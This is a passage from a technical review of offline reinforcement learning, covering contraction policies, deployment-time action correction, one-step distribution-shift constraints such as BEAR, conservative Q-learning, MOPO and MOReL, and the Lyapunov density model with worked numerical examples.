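Rezazadeh, Kia and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Contraction Policies from Offline Data*, bound the difference between the two. Their method is truly offline and uses contraction of trajectories, which is separate from the contraction of value updates described earlier. A system contracts if any two neighbouring runs come closer together. In s' = 0.5s, for instance, runs that start 0.2 apart are 0.1 apart after one step. Training has four steps:

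1. Fit a neural-network model of the dynamics to the log.
2. Pair each recorded state with a randomly chosen neighbour.
3. Advance both states through the model under the current policy, and penalise the policy if the distance between them grows. A second network learns how to weight the distance.
4. Add a penalty for ending far from the target after a fixed number of steps.

The guarantee for the real system depends on how well the log covers the allowed states and actions. The model's error is at most its largest error on the log plus KD, where K bounds how quickly the error changes with distance and D is the largest distance from any allowed state-action pair to the nearest recorded pair. If the largest recorded error is 0.01, K = 0.5 and D = 0.4, the bound is 0.21. The real system contracts, in an approximate and averaged sense, if the model contracts strongly enough to offset this error.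 A single large gap in the log raises the bound everywhere, and K must be estimated from the data.

The method thus assumes broad coverage instead of limiting distribution shift. Unlike a Lyapunov density model, which would steer the system toward well-covered states, it pulls the system toward the target whether or not the log covers the route. Contraction does reduce the damage from model errors, as Rezazadeh and colleagues found by training controllers for a simulated drone on five models of decreasing quality. The table gives the average tracking error from 256 starting states:

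| Model's test error (×10⁻⁵) | With contraction | Without contraction | Planning with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.67 | 1.91 | 2.39 | 2.16 |
| 8.19 | 2.03 | 2.53 | 2.97 |
| 11.4 | 2.21 | 3.32 | 6.46 |
| 15.8 | 2.89 | 5.39 | failed |
| 26.4 | 3.57 | failed | failed |

The contraction policy also had a lower average error than conservative Q-learning, an offline method that lowers the value estimates of unrecorded actions. However, the logs came from a planner that knew the true dynamics, so these results do not show how well the method works with poor or patchy data. *Contractive Diffusion Policies* (2026) later applied contraction to another part of offline learning, the random sampling process that generates a policy's actions.

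### Correcting actions at deployment

Durkin, Stolte and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction*, leave the trained policy unchanged and adjust each action just before it takes effect. They train a network on logged data to predict a cost c(s,a), the distance of a chemical reactor's temperature and polymer concentration from their set values. The network's structure makes the predicted cost convex in the action, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. At each step, the controller shifts the proposed action slightly in the direction that lowers the predicted cost. If the predicted cost is (a − 2)² + 3 and the policy proposes a = 5, the slope is 6, and a step of 0.1 times the slope changes the action to 4.4.

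The training data came from simulated runs of simple industrial controllers with random settings. Scores are scaled so that the worst of these runs gets 0 and the best gets 100. The correction raised the average score of behaviour cloning, which copies recorded actions, from 39.5 to 71.3. It raised the average for implicit Q-learning, a stronger offline method that evaluates only recorded actions, from 92.0 to 92.3. During reactor startup, implicit Q-learning's average fell from 98.6 to 96.7 with the correction, but its worst run improved from 72.7 to 81.1.

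Convexity made the cost predictions less accurate, with an average error of 2.20 compared with 0.47 for an ordinary network. Yet the convex network reduced the actual cost more consistently, because choosing a correction depended more on a reliable slope than on an accurate prediction. The two networks often disagreed on whether to raise or lower the coolant temperature.

Training is offline and needs no model of the dynamics. But the size of the correction needed careful tuning because large steps caused overshoot and instability, and on a real plant that tuning might require live trials. Durkin and colleagues call the cost Lyapunov-like but state that they did not train it as a Lyapunov function, and no condition requires it to fall from one step to the next. Convexity guarantees that any local minimum of the predicted cost is also global, but the method does not limit distribution shift,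 so that minimum may lie at an action that no recorded controller took.

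## One-step constraints in offline learning and their failure over long horizons (2019 to 2021)

Before Lyapunov ideas reached offline reinforcement learning, methods kept the policy close to the recorded actions, lowered the estimated values of unfamiliar actions, or penalised the policy where a learned model of the system was uncertain. Each of these constraints applies to one state and one action at a time. They reduce overestimation from extrapolation error, but a policy that satisfies them at every step can still drift away from the data over a long run.

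### Keeping the policy near recorded actions

A policy constraint limits how far the learned policy π may differ from the behaviour policy β in each state:

D(π(·|s), β(·|s)) ≤ ε

D measures the distance between two distributions over actions. Many methods use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities of individual actions. Levine and colleagues consider this too strict, because if the behaviour policy acts at random, a policy with similar probabilities must also act almost at random, even though the log covers every action.

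Kumar and colleagues therefore constrain only the support, the set of actions that the behaviour policy takes with at least some small probability ε. Their method, BEAR (bootstrapping error accumulation reduction), aims for

π(a|s) = 0 wherever β(a|s) < ε

In the earlier example, an unrecorded action with an estimate of 20 raised the value of the preceding state from 5.5 to 19. If the behaviour policy chose equally often between the two recorded actions, worth 5 and 4, a policy that copied it would average 4.5, and the update would give 1 + 0.9 × 4.5 = 5.05. A support constraint lets the policy always take the better recorded action, which gives the correct value of 5.5.

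BEAR can only approximate this rule, because β is unknown. It measures the distance between a few recorded actions and a few of the policy's own using the maximum mean discrepancy, which needs only samples, and keeps the average distance over recorded states below 0.05. The policy can therefore depart far from the recorded actions in one state if it stays close to them in the others. On logs of a million transitions from partly trained policies, BEAR consistently outperformed batch-constrained Q-learning, the earlier method of Fujimoto and colleagues, which stays closer to the behaviour policy. It was also the only method in the comparison that learned from both random and near-optimal data.

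The constraint applies to the next action a' in the Bellman update during training, and to the action the policy is about to take at deployment. It does not depend on the state that action leads to.

### Lowering the values of unfamiliar actions

Conservative Q-learning (2020) leaves the policy free and changes the value function instead. As Levine and colleagues describe it, training minimises

Bellman error + α × [average Q(s,a) over actions from μ − average Q(s,a) over recorded actions]

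The distribution μ weights each action in proportion to the exponential of its estimated value. If the estimates are 5 and 4 for the recorded actions and 20 for the unrecorded one, the unrecorded action gets more than 99.999% of the weight, so the penalty lowers almost only that action's estimate. The Bellman error term keeps the estimates for the recorded actions near their correct values.

If the average over recorded actions is not subtracted and α is suitable, the method's value estimates never exceed the true values but are often far below them. Subtracting that average weakens the guarantee, making the estimate a lower bound only on average under the current policy, but this version performed best. On small datasets, it can still undervalue a good action that appears only a few times in the log.

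The penalty applies only during training, and only to the current action in states from the dataset. Training has not adjusted any value estimates in states outside the dataset, so the policy may again prefer an action whose value is overestimated.

### Penalising uncertain models

Model-based methods can evaluate unrecorded states because they train the policy on simulated runs. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a penalty from the reward at each simulated step:

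r̃(s,a) = r(s,a) − λu(s,a)

Here u(s,a) is an upper bound on the error of the model's prediction. The penalised return is then a lower bound on the real one, for the following reasons:

1. At each simulated step, the model's error changes the expected value of the next state by some amount.
2. The discounted sum of these changes, multiplied by γ, is exactly the difference between the simulated and real returns.
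3. If no reward exceeds R in size, no value exceeds R/(1−γ). Each change is therefore at most R/(1−γ) times the model's error.
4. Subtracting λu with λ = γR/(1−γ) at every step is therefore enough to cover the difference.

With γ = 0.99 and R = 1, λ is 99. A model error of 0.05 then lowers the reward by 4.95 per step, almost five times the largest possible reward. In practice, users tune λ, and *MOPO* takes u to be the largest standard deviation that any model in an ensemble predicts, according to *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024). The lower bound is not guaranteed for this version, because a predicted standard deviation can be smaller than the true error.

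Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, use a hard limit. Any state and action for which they cannot guarantee the model's accuracy leads to an artificial state called HALT, which the system never leaves and which gives a reward of −κ at every step. In practice, as *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes, the method trains several models and applies the limit where they disagree too much:

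the largest distance between any two models' predicted next states > threshold

The method had the best result on 12 of 20 benchmark combinations of task and dataset, against 5 for the best earlier algorithm.

These penalties apply at every step of a simulated run, so the value function includes the penalties for later unfamiliar states when it evaluates the present action. This is the closest that the methods of 2020 came to looking ahead, but they add up discounted penalties instead of recording the worst point in the run. Yu and colleagues see this as an advantage because it lets their policy take a few risky steps and then return to familiar states. But it also lets the policy leave the data permanently if the reward outweighs the penalties.

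Suppose γ = 0.99 and κ = 1. One policy earns 1 per step for 200 steps and then enters HALT, while another earns 0.7 per step forever in states covered by the data. Their discounted returns are about 73 and 70, so the learner selects the first policy, even though it is certain to leave the states covered by the data.

The penalty also has to be high where the model is wrong. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that neural networks rarely give reliable uncertainty estimates, and that offline learning needs estimates that are reliable away from the training data. Levine and colleagues add that poor estimates are less of a problem for exploration, because an online learner can try some bad actions without serious harm.

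### How small departures add up

Suppose a policy has a 1% chance of leaving familiar states at each step. Over 200 steps, the probability that it leaves at least once is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. To reduce this to 5%, the chance per step would have to be about 1 in 3,900.

The damage depends on what happens next. The table compares a policy that returns immediately with one that never returns, both with a 1% chance of leaving per step:

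| Steps in the run | Runs that leave | Average steps outside, immediate return | Average steps outside, no return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 50 | 39% | 0.5 | 11 |
| 200 | 87% | 2 | 114 |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 10 | 901 |

If the policy returns immediately after leaving, a run five times as long spends five times as many steps outside. If it never returns, lengthening the run from 10 to 50 steps multiplies the number of steps outside by about 20. This growth is roughly quadratic as long as few runs have left, because a longer run has more chances to leave and more time outside afterwards. It slows later only because the number of steps outside cannot exceed the length of the run.

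Levine and colleagues use a known theorem on imitation learning to quantify how mistakes accumulate over long horizons. A policy learns from a log that gives the optimal action for every recorded state, and it errs with probability ε on states like those in the log. Over H steps, the best possible bound on its expected number of mistakes is H²ε plus a constant. If the learner could instead obtain the correct actions for the states it visits itself, the bound would be Hε plus a constant. The theorem concerns imitation, not offline reinforcement learning, but it shows that even perfect labels do not remove the effect of state shift.

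### What the error bounds assume

Kumar and colleagues prove a similar result for value learning. They restrict the Bellman update to a set Π of allowed policies, which gives the distribution-constrained backup:

Q(s,a) ← r(s,a) + γ × max over π in Π of [average Q(s',a') for a' drawn from π]

This update still has a single fixed point. After many rounds with imperfect fitting, the average difference between the learned policy's value and the optimal value is at most

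γ/(1−γ)² × C(Π) × δ + A(Π)/(1−γ)

The first term contains δ, the largest average fitting error on the data across the allowed policies. C(Π), the concentrability coefficient, measures how much more often the allowed policies can visit a state than that state appears in the data. It is 1 if the behaviour policy is the only allowed one, and can be infinite if other policies reach states outside the data. A(Π) is the value lost in a single update because the best policy may not be in Π. Allowing more policies reduces A(Π) but increases C(Π).

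With γ = 0.99, the factor γ/(1−γ)² is 9,900. If δ = 0.001 and C(Π) = 5, the first term is 49.5, about half the largest possible value when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

A support constraint keeps C(Π) finite, but the bound on C(Π) depends on how often the data contains the rarest state that the allowed policies can reach. If that state makes up 0.1% of the data, with ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the bound is about 89,000 times the behaviour policy's own coefficient.

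A policy can reach states this rare by taking one unusual action after another. Suppose the behaviour policy turns left with probability 0.1 at every step and the support threshold is 0.05. The constraint then allows the learned policy to turn left every time. Only one recorded run in ten billion would start with ten left turns in a row, so the log almost certainly lacks the state they lead to, even though each turn satisfied the constraint. Kang and colleagues later gave a counterexample for planners that check data density one step at a time.

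The bound for *MOReL* makes the time of departure explicit. Let m be the largest model error in the region that counts as known, and let T be the step at which the optimal policy first leaves that region. Apart from errors in planning and in the starting distribution, Kidambi and colleagues show that the learned policy falls short of the optimal one by at most

4γRm/(1−γ)² + 2R/(1−γ) × average of γᵀ

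With γ = 0.99, R = 1 and m = 0.001, the first term is 39.6, and returns can differ by at most 200. The second term is about 181 if the optimal policy leaves the region covered by the data at step 10, about 27 if it leaves at step 200, and zero if it never leaves. More data reduce m, but the second term remains if the log never covers the optimal policy's route.

All these bounds contain the factor 1/(1−γ)², where 1/(1−γ) is roughly the number of steps that matter under discounting. Kidambi and colleagues also proved a lower bound, which Levine and colleagues interpret as showing that no offline method can avoid quadratic growth with the horizon in the worst case. A Lyapunov constraint cannot avoid this growth in the worst case either, and can help only where some good policy stays within the data.

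### Bootstrapping, model rollouts and deployment

"Horizon" can mean the number of updates a value passes through during training, the number of consecutive predictions from a learned model, or the number of steps the policy runs on the real system. Shortening one of these does not necessarily reduce the errors that come from the others.

In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025), Park, Frans and colleagues trained four standard offline methods on up to a billion transitions from difficult simulated robot tasks. None solved all four tasks, and networks up to 35 times larger did not fix this. They then studied the bootstrapping horizon as a possible cause, using a chain of up to 4,096 states in which one action leads forward and the other back to the start. A learner that bootstrapped after every step had much larger value errors than one that bootstrapped every 64 steps, although both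 fitted their training targets about equally well. The errors also grew with distance from the goal. In the longest chain, the 64-step learner needs 64 updates to pass a value back to the start, compared with 4,096 for the one-step learner.

Longer steps also improved results on many of the robot tasks. Park and colleagues had removed goals that required generalisation outside the data and checked that the logs had enough coverage. Their results therefore show that bootstrapping errors can limit performance even without distribution shift, but they are not evidence about drift at deployment.

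A return over several recorded steps includes the behaviour policy's mistakes, so it can be too low as an estimate of what a better policy would earn. Yang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Lifted Bellman Linear Programming for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use such returns only as lower limits:

V(s) ≥ discounted reward over K recorded steps + γᴷ × V(state K steps later)

If the dynamics are deterministic, the best policy can always repeat the recorded actions, so a poor recorded run does not lower the estimate. In an idealised version of the method, these limits never slow the spread of values and can speed it up. When the K-step limit binds and the recorded path is optimal, one round multiplies the error bound by γᴷ instead of γ, or about 0.61 instead of 0.99 for γ = 0.99 and K = 50.

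Errors in a model's rollout grow because each prediction is the starting point for the next. A bound reported by Levine and colleagues also contains 1/(1−γ)², multiplied by the sum of the model's error and twice the policy's deviation from the behaviour policy. *MOPO* limits the growth by starting short simulated runs from recorded states. *Beyond Penalization* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) predicts only one step ahead. It rewards an unfamiliar action if the predicted next state is familiar and has at least as high a value as the state the best familiar action would reach. Otherwise, it pulls the action's value towards the lowest possible value.

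Predicting only one step ahead prevents errors from compounding, but it can miss that the system will leave the data on the second step. In the earlier system s' = 2s + a, the step from 1.2 to 1.4 ends in a state the data covers, but every action from 1.4 leads to a state outside the data.

At deployment, the horizon is the length of the real run. Limiting the KL divergence from the behaviour policy to ε at each step also limits how far the state distribution shifts, but the bound Levine and colleagues give on that shift grows as ε/(1−γ)². With γ = 0.99, ε would have to be around 0.0001 to keep the bound near 1, which leaves little room to improve on the behaviour policy. They call the bound very loose in practice, however.

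Jiang and Xie show that recorded runs quickly become less likely to match a new policy as they get longer. If the behaviour policy chooses at random between two actions and the new policy always takes a particular one, only about one recorded run in a billion matches the new policy for 30 steps. An evaluation method that reweights whole runs therefore needs exponentially more data as runs get longer. Methods that use value functions avoid this problem as long as the data cover the states and actions that the new policy visits, even if no recorded run matches it from start to finish. State shift can remove that coverage, and neither longer bootstrapping steps nor shorter model rollouts restore it.

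### When one-step constraints are enough

BEAR and conservative Q-learning need no model of the dynamics, and each adds only one constraint or penalty to ordinary training. A function that accounts for future steps must be learned from the logged data, usually through bootstrapping, which adds another source of error. In 2020, Levine and colleagues judged that policy constraints and conservative values were outperforming methods that relied only on uncertainty about the value function.

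One-step constraints can even keep the system inside the data forever if the behaviour policy already stabilises it. In the system s' = 2s + a, suppose the behaviour policy takes a = −1.5s plus random noise between −0.2 and 0.2, and the recorded runs start from states throughout the interval from −0.4 to 0.4. The next state is 0.5s plus the noise, so its magnitude is at most 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.4. The interval is therefore invariant under any policy that takes only supported actions, and no Lyapunov function is needed.

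This works because every supported action from a covered state leads to another covered state. If the noise ranges from −0.3 to 0.3 instead and recording stops at 0.4, a policy at s = 0.4 can take a supported action that leads to 0.5, outside the data.

A constraint on actions can also be stricter than necessary, because a support constraint forbids an unrecorded action even if it would lead straight back to a well-covered state. Kumar and colleagues acknowledged that limiting the distribution of states directly could be less conservative, especially when the log contains data from several policies, but they left such methods to future work.

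## The Lyapunov density model: definition and guarantee (2022)

One-step constraints fail when a familiar action leads to a state from which every route ends outside the data. *Keeping learning-based control safe by regulating distributional shift* (Kang, 2022) illustrates this with a drone that flies straight because no tree blocks its next step, and then cannot turn in time. Kang and colleagues addressed the problem at the 2022 International Conference on Machine Learning by treating the training data as a safety constraint. Their Lyapunov density model (LDM) gives each state and action a value that accounts for the least familiar point the system will have to pass through later. The look-ahead happens once, before deployment, so the controller only has to check one value per step. *In-Distribution Barrier Functions* (Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues, 2023) calls the LDM a notable exception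 among density-based methods, which otherwise ignore control invariance.

### Two conditions on one function

The method assumes deterministic dynamics, s' = f(s,a). P(s,a) is the density of a state and action in the training data, and the energy is

E(s,a) = −ln P(s,a)

A density of 0.30 gives an energy of 1.204, and a density of 0.01 gives 4.605. P depends on how often the state appears in the data and how often the behaviour policy takes the action there. If a state makes up 0.1% of the data and the behaviour policy always takes the same action in it, that pair has a density of 0.001. An action that the policy takes 1% of the time, in a state that makes up 30% of the data, has a higher density of 0.003. A limit on P therefore covers both state and action shift, whereas BEAR's support constraint considers only how likely the action is within its state.

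An LDM is a function G(s,a) that meets two conditions:

- No-rise condition: after any state and action, at least one next action a' gives G(s',a') ≤ G(s,a).
- Density condition: G(s,a) ≥ E(s,a) for every state and action.

The no-rise condition comes from control Lyapunov functions. The density condition replaces the equilibrium and rules out most constant functions that would otherwise qualify. A constant function is an LDM only if its value is at least the maximum energy, and it then gives no information about which actions to avoid. Kang and colleagues also require G to be continuous, but the proof of their main theorem does not use continuity.

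For a chosen density c, the level set contains every pair (s,a) with G(s,a) ≤ −ln c. The theorem guarantees that from any pair in this set, some sequence of later actions keeps the system in the set forever, with a density of at least c at every step. The proof extends the earlier argument for Lyapunov functions. The no-rise condition ensures that the controller can always choose a next action that does not raise G, so every later pair can stay in the level set. The density condition then gives E(sₜ,aₜ) ≤ G(sₜ,aₜ) ≤ −ln c at every step, so P(sₜ,aₜ) ≥ c.

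The level set consists of state-action pairs because a state may be safe with one action and not with another. The same function G works for every threshold c, so a user can change c without recomputing G.

The numerical value of c has little meaning when states and actions are continuous, because densities then depend on the units. Measuring a speed in centimetres per second instead of metres per second divides every density by 100 and adds 4.605 to every energy. Adding 4.605 to an LDM for the old energies gives an LDM for the new ones, so the level sets stay the same if the threshold on the LDM also rises by 4.605.

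### The least restrictive model

Many functions can satisfy both conditions for the same data, and some forbid more than necessary. Kang and colleagues call an LDM maximal if each of its level sets is the largest possible one for its density. They give it in closed form:

G(s₀,a₀) = min over later actions of [max over t ≥ 0 of E(sₜ,aₜ)]

G is the worst-case value with energy as the penalty. If G is 1.897, the best the controller can do is keep the density at or above e^(−1.897), about 0.15, for the whole run.

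The same derivation as in reachability reduces it to a single step:

G(s,a) = max{E(s,a), min over a' of G(s',a')}

The formula gives an LDM because G is at least E(s,a), which satisfies the density condition, and at least the smallest G(s',a'), which satisfies the no-rise condition.

No other LDM can have larger level sets than the maximal model. Suppose every pair in a set has density at least c, and some choice of actions keeps the system in the set forever. Starting from any pair in the set, those actions keep the energy at or below −ln c at every step. G is the minimum over all action sequences, so it is also at most −ln c, and the pair belongs to the maximal model's level set. "Maximal" refers to the size of the level sets. The model's values are the lowest of any LDM, because a lower G permits more actions.

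### Computing the model by repeated updates

The equation for G also gives the update that computes it:

G(s,a) ← max{E(s,a), min over a' of G(s',a')}

This is the min-max Bellman update from reachability, with E(s,a) in place of h(s). Kang and colleagues also allow a discount factor before the second term, which is 1 in the exact version.

The computation starts from G = E, and Kang explains each update as a correction. If every possible next state-action pair has a higher value than the current one, no controller can keep the system at its current density, so the update raises the current value to the lowest of those values.

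Suppose a controller in state A can go left or right. Left leads to B and then to D, where the system stays, while right leads to C, where it also stays. B, C and D each allow only one action, and the remaining 9% of the data lies elsewhere.

| State and action | Density | Energy E | G after one update | G after two updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, left | 0.30 | 1.204 | 1.386 | 4.605 |
| A, right | 0.20 | 1.609 | 1.897 | 1.897 |
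| B | 0.25 | 1.386 | 4.605 | 4.605 |
| C | 0.15 | 1.897 | 1.897 | 1.897 |
| D | 0.01 | 4.605 | 4.605 | 4.605 |

With a threshold of 0.1, a pair passes if its value is at most 2.303. Based on density alone, both actions at A pass, and left has the lower value. Left still has the lower value after one update, because its value reflects B but not yet D. The second update takes the energy of D into account, which raises the value of left to 4.605, so only right passes. A third update leaves the values unchanged.

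Raising the threshold to 0.18 lowers the highest permitted value to 1.715. Density alone would still permit both actions at A, but the LDM permits neither, because the density falls below 0.18 on every route from A.

Starting from E makes the values approach the maximal model from below:

1. After k updates, G is the lowest worst-case energy that the controller can achieve over the present step and the next k steps.
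2. Looking one step further can reveal a higher energy but cannot remove one that the run has already met, so no value ever falls.
3. An infinite run contains those same k + 1 steps, so no value ever exceeds that of the maximal model.

A sequence that never falls and stays below a finite bound must converge. Kang and colleagues conclude that it converges to the maximal model, but this step needs a further condition. In one counterexample, the controller can choose any whole number n in some state, after which the system spends n steps in well-covered states and then leaves the data. For every k, choosing n above k keeps the system in well-covered states for the next k steps, so no finite number of updates raises the value of entering that state, even though every choice eventually leads outside the data.

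Bertsekas (1972), in *Infinite Time Reachability*, had studied the same recursion for sets of states. He showed that the regions from which a controller can obey a constraint for n steps may not approach the region from which it can obey the constraint forever, but that they do under a compactness assumption. Li and Liu (2016), in *Invariance Control Synthesis for Switched Systems*, give a version for systems that switch between a finite number of continuous modes, where a closed and bounded permitted region is enough.

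An LDM meets the requirement if the dynamics are continuous and the pairs with density at least c form a closed, bounded set, as they do for Gaussian data. With discrete states and actions, an LDM always meets it. The densities then sum to 1, so at most 1/c pairs can have a density of c or more. Each update that changes the level set removes at least one of these pairs, and once an update leaves the set unchanged, the set is final. For c = 0.1, the set is final after at most ten updates.

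Stopping the updates too early is unsafe. Rungger and Tabuada (2016) point out in *Computing Robust Controlled Invariant Sets of Linear Systems* that the intermediate sets are generally not invariant. In the earlier system s' = 2s + a, suppose the data evenly covers all states between −1.5 and 1.5 and all actions between −1 and 1. The largest state in the level set is 1.25 after one update, 1.125 after two and 1.0625 after three, but the controller can keep the system inside the data only from states up to 1. Each update halves the excess, so no finite number of updates removes it.

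Starting above the maximal model causes a different problem, because values that are too high may never fall, as in reachability. In the example with states A to D, if the value at C starts at 5, it stays at 5. Going right then also gets a value of 5, and the controller is not allowed to take either action at A. This solution still satisfies both conditions, so its guarantee holds, but it forbids a good action. For linear systems without disturbances, Rungger and Tabuada describe a related computation that starts from a set containing only the origin. Every set it produces is invariant, so stopping it early loses only some permitted states.

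### Why planning further ahead does not replace the LDM

Kang and colleagues construct a case in which applying the density limit to several future steps at once fails for any fixed planning horizon H, even though the planner knows the dynamics and the data density exactly.

States and actions are integers, s' = s + a, the reward equals the action, and each run starts at 0. The data resembles trajectories that move only left or only right in steps of 1 for H steps. Those that reach −H stay there for one more step, while those that reach H take one random action out of K and then end. Each state-action pair along the way has density 1/(2(H+1)), as does standing still at −H. At H, the same total density is spread over K actions, so increasing K can make each of them as rare as desired.

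Take H = 10 and K = 100. The common pairs have a density of 1/22, or about 0.045, and each action at state 10 has a density of 1/2,200. Let the threshold be 0.04. The run then goes as follows:

1. At 0, the planner considers ten steps to the right. They take place in states 0 to 9, so every pair passes the density limit, and the plan earns a reward of 10. Ten steps to the left would also pass but earn −10.
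2. The planner moves right to state 1 and plans again. The only recorded action there is another step right, and the tenth step of any new plan would need an action at state 10, where none is common enough. No plan passes any more.
3. The data contains no way back from states 1 to 9, so every recorded route leads to state 10.

For the first step, the maximal LDM assigns 7.70 to moving right and 3.09 to moving left. The threshold corresponds to 3.22, so only moving left is allowed. The controller moves the player to −10 and keeps it there, with a density of 1/22 at every step, and gives up a planned reward of 10. Although each recording lasts only 11 actions, the guarantee covers an infinite run because the data includes an action that leaves the player at −10.

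A planner that looked 11 steps ahead would reject the move to the right, but it would fail in a longer corridor. For discrete data, a horizon above 1/c is always enough. At most 1/c pairs have a density of c or more, so a plan that stays at that density for more than 1/c steps must repeat a pair, and the controller could follow the resulting loop forever. With c = 0.0001, however, that means planning more than 10,000 steps ahead. Kang and colleagues note that planners with learned models use horizons as short as 10 or 20 steps, because longer plans take more computation and accumulate prediction errors.

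The loop argument also shows that, for discrete data, if no loop has a density of at least c throughout, the level set at c is empty and the LDM permits no action at that threshold. Staying in a single state counts as a loop.

### How the behaviour policy determines the level set

Two datasets can cover the same states equally well and still leave very different level sets. Kang and colleagues demonstrate this with a linear system whose state has two coordinates, x₁ and x₂. In continuous time it obeys

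dx₁/dt = βx₁ + ωx₂
dx₂/dt = −ωx₁ + βx₂ + a

with β and ω both positive. Without control, ω rotates the state around the origin and β pushes it outward, so the system spirals away. The action acts directly only on x₂ but can bring the whole system back to the origin.

Computing the maximal LDM with the exact update on a grid of 201 × 201 states and 101 actions, about four million points, took about a minute on an ordinary laptop. G depends on the action as well as the state, so the grid needs an extra dimension for each action variable, and the method becomes impractical with fewer state variables than grid-based reachability does.

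In one dataset, the states uniformly cover a bounded region and the actions are random with mean zero. High-density actions are therefore near zero, which is too weak to stop the outward spiral except very close to the origin, so the level set for a high density is tiny. In the other dataset, the actions come from a noisy linear-quadratic regulator, a standard controller that stabilises the system. High-density actions are therefore close to the stabilising ones, and the level set keeps most of the original high-density region.

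The system s' = 2s + a shows the same contrast. Suppose the data covers all states from −10 to 10 evenly, the noise in the actions is Gaussian, and the threshold admits only actions within 0.1 of the behaviour policy's average. If that average is zero, the largest permitted correction is 0.1, so the controller can keep the state only between −0.1 and 0.1, which is 1% of the range. If the average is −1.5s, the whole range is invariant, because even from 10 the system moves to 5.1 or below.

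An LDM differs most from a density limit when the recorded actions let the system drift. But in that case it may be able to protect only a few states, and it cannot protect more than the recorded actions allow.

In a third dataset, the data forms a ring around the origin. The level set is also a ring, and from any state in the level set, always taking the action with the lowest G keeps the system circling. From another state, where the data density is above the threshold but no action has a low enough G, every policy leaves the high-density region, including this one. The system can therefore stay within the data even when the data doesn't include a resting point.

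### Density models and control Lyapunov functions as special cases

The energy E is itself an LDM whenever every state and action can be followed by an action that is at least as familiar. The simplest case is a static system, s' = s, where the controller can repeat any action in the same state, so the energy need never rise. Looking ahead then adds no information, and the maximal LDM equals E.

An LDM yields a control Lyapunov function if the data has its peak at an equilibrium. Kang and colleagues prove this when G grows without limit far from the origin and has its only minimum at (sₑ,aₑ), where the action aₑ holds the system in the state sₑ. The control Lyapunov function is

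W(s) = min over a of G(s,a) − G(sₑ,aₑ)

Subtracting the minimum makes W zero at sₑ, and W is positive everywhere else because the minimum is unique. If the controller takes the action with the lowest G in s, the no-rise condition means that some action in the next state s' has a G no higher, so W(s') ≤ W(s).

In the system s' = 2s + a, suppose the recorded states follow a bell curve around zero and the behaviour policy is a = −1.5s plus Gaussian noise, with variances that give the energy

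E(s,a) = s² + (a + 1.5s)² + 1.145

The constant 1.145 is ln π, which makes the density sum to 1. From any next state s', the controller can take a' = −1.5s' and then halve the state at every step, so the worst energy from there on is (s')² + 1.145. Hence

G(s,a) = max{s² + (a + 1.5s)², (2s + a)²} + 1.145

For a given s, the lowest value is s² + 1.145, at a = −1.5s. Subtracting the minimum over s, which is 1.145, leaves W(s) = s². This is the Lyapunov function from the first section for the same system and controller, now obtained from the data density and the dynamics.

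The result is weaker than convergence to the equilibrium, since W only has to be kept from rising. *Lyapunov-Guided Self-Alignment* (2026), which is about adapting policies at deployment, uses a stricter definition that requires G to be zero at an equilibrium and positive elsewhere. It concludes that always taking the action with the lowest G brings the system to that equilibrium. The original definition has neither requirement, and G can be negative where the density exceeds 1. Even the stricter conditions do not guarantee convergence. A static system with its highest density at zero can satisfy them once a constant is subtracted from its energy, but it never leaves its starting state.

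### What the controller still has to do

The theorem guarantees that a safe continuation exists, but the controller must still choose it. Consider the system s' = 2s + a, with data on states between −1.5 and 1.5 and actions between −1 and 1. The state-action pair (0.9, −1) is in the level set and leads to the state 0.8. At 0.8, only actions from −1 to −0.6 give pairs in the level set. The action −0.3 appears in the data just as often and leads to 1.3, which the data also covers, but from 1.3 every action in the data leads to a state outside it.

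The controller therefore has to check G at every step. The safest policy always takes the action with the lowest G, but it ignores the task. Kang and colleagues instead let a planner maximise the reward among actions that satisfy G(s,a) ≤ −ln c. If G is exact and the planner starts with a permitted action, it never runs out of them, because each permitted action leads to a state that has at least one. The density limit lacked this property in the corridor example, where the planner had no acceptable plan after one step.

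If the initial state has no permitted action, the guarantee does not apply at that threshold, and the user must accept a lower density or start elsewhere. The guarantee also depends on deterministic dynamics. If the next state is partly random, the no-rise condition must hold for every possible outcome, because a condition that holds only on average would let some runs leave the data. Errors in learning G also weaken the guarantee.

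Staying near the training data does not ensure accurate predictions or physical safety either. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that a model can be wrong even where the density is high. If a log contains many recordings of a fallen robot, that state has high density and is easy to remain in, so an LDM computed from the density alone will permit it.

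## Training a Lyapunov density model from recorded data, and its tests (2022)

Computing an LDM on a grid requires the true dynamics, the true density and a system with few variables. An offline learner has only a log of transitions, and even a simulated one-legged robot can have 15 state and action variables. Kang and colleagues therefore use the same log to train neural networks for the density, the function G and a policy trained to choose the action with the lowest G. They acknowledge that a learned LDM, which is meant to prevent distribution shift, can itself be wrong in unfamiliar situations.

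### The training algorithm

Training starts with the energy E, which is computed using a normalising flow. This neural network learns an invertible transformation that turns the data into a simple distribution with a known density formula. The density at a data point is the known density at the transformed point times the factor by which the transformation stretches space around the data point. For example, if doubling every value turns the data into a standard bell curve, whose density at zero is 0.399, the density of the data at zero is 2 × 0.399 = 0.798. The trained flow stays fixed and assigns an energy to every recorded pair.

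The rest of the algorithm is a modified soft actor-critic. Each round has four steps:

1. Draw 256 recorded transitions (s, a, s') and look up E(s,a) for each.
2. Compute the policy's action π(s') in each next state. The policy network stands in for the exact minimum over a', which is hard to find when actions are continuous.
3. Move two separate G networks toward the target max{E(s,a), γ × G(s',π(s'))}. The G in the target is the larger of two estimates, which come from slowly updated copies of the two networks.
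4. Adjust the policy so that its actions in recorded states have a lower G, while keeping some randomness in its choices.

The training target for the Lyapunov density model uses the larger of the two networks' estimates, because the policy is trained to minimize the value and would tend to favor actions whose values are underestimated. If the networks give −2 and 7 for an unfamiliar action, the target uses 7. Ordinary soft actor-critic uses the smaller estimate because its policy is trained to maximize the value, which makes overestimates the problem.

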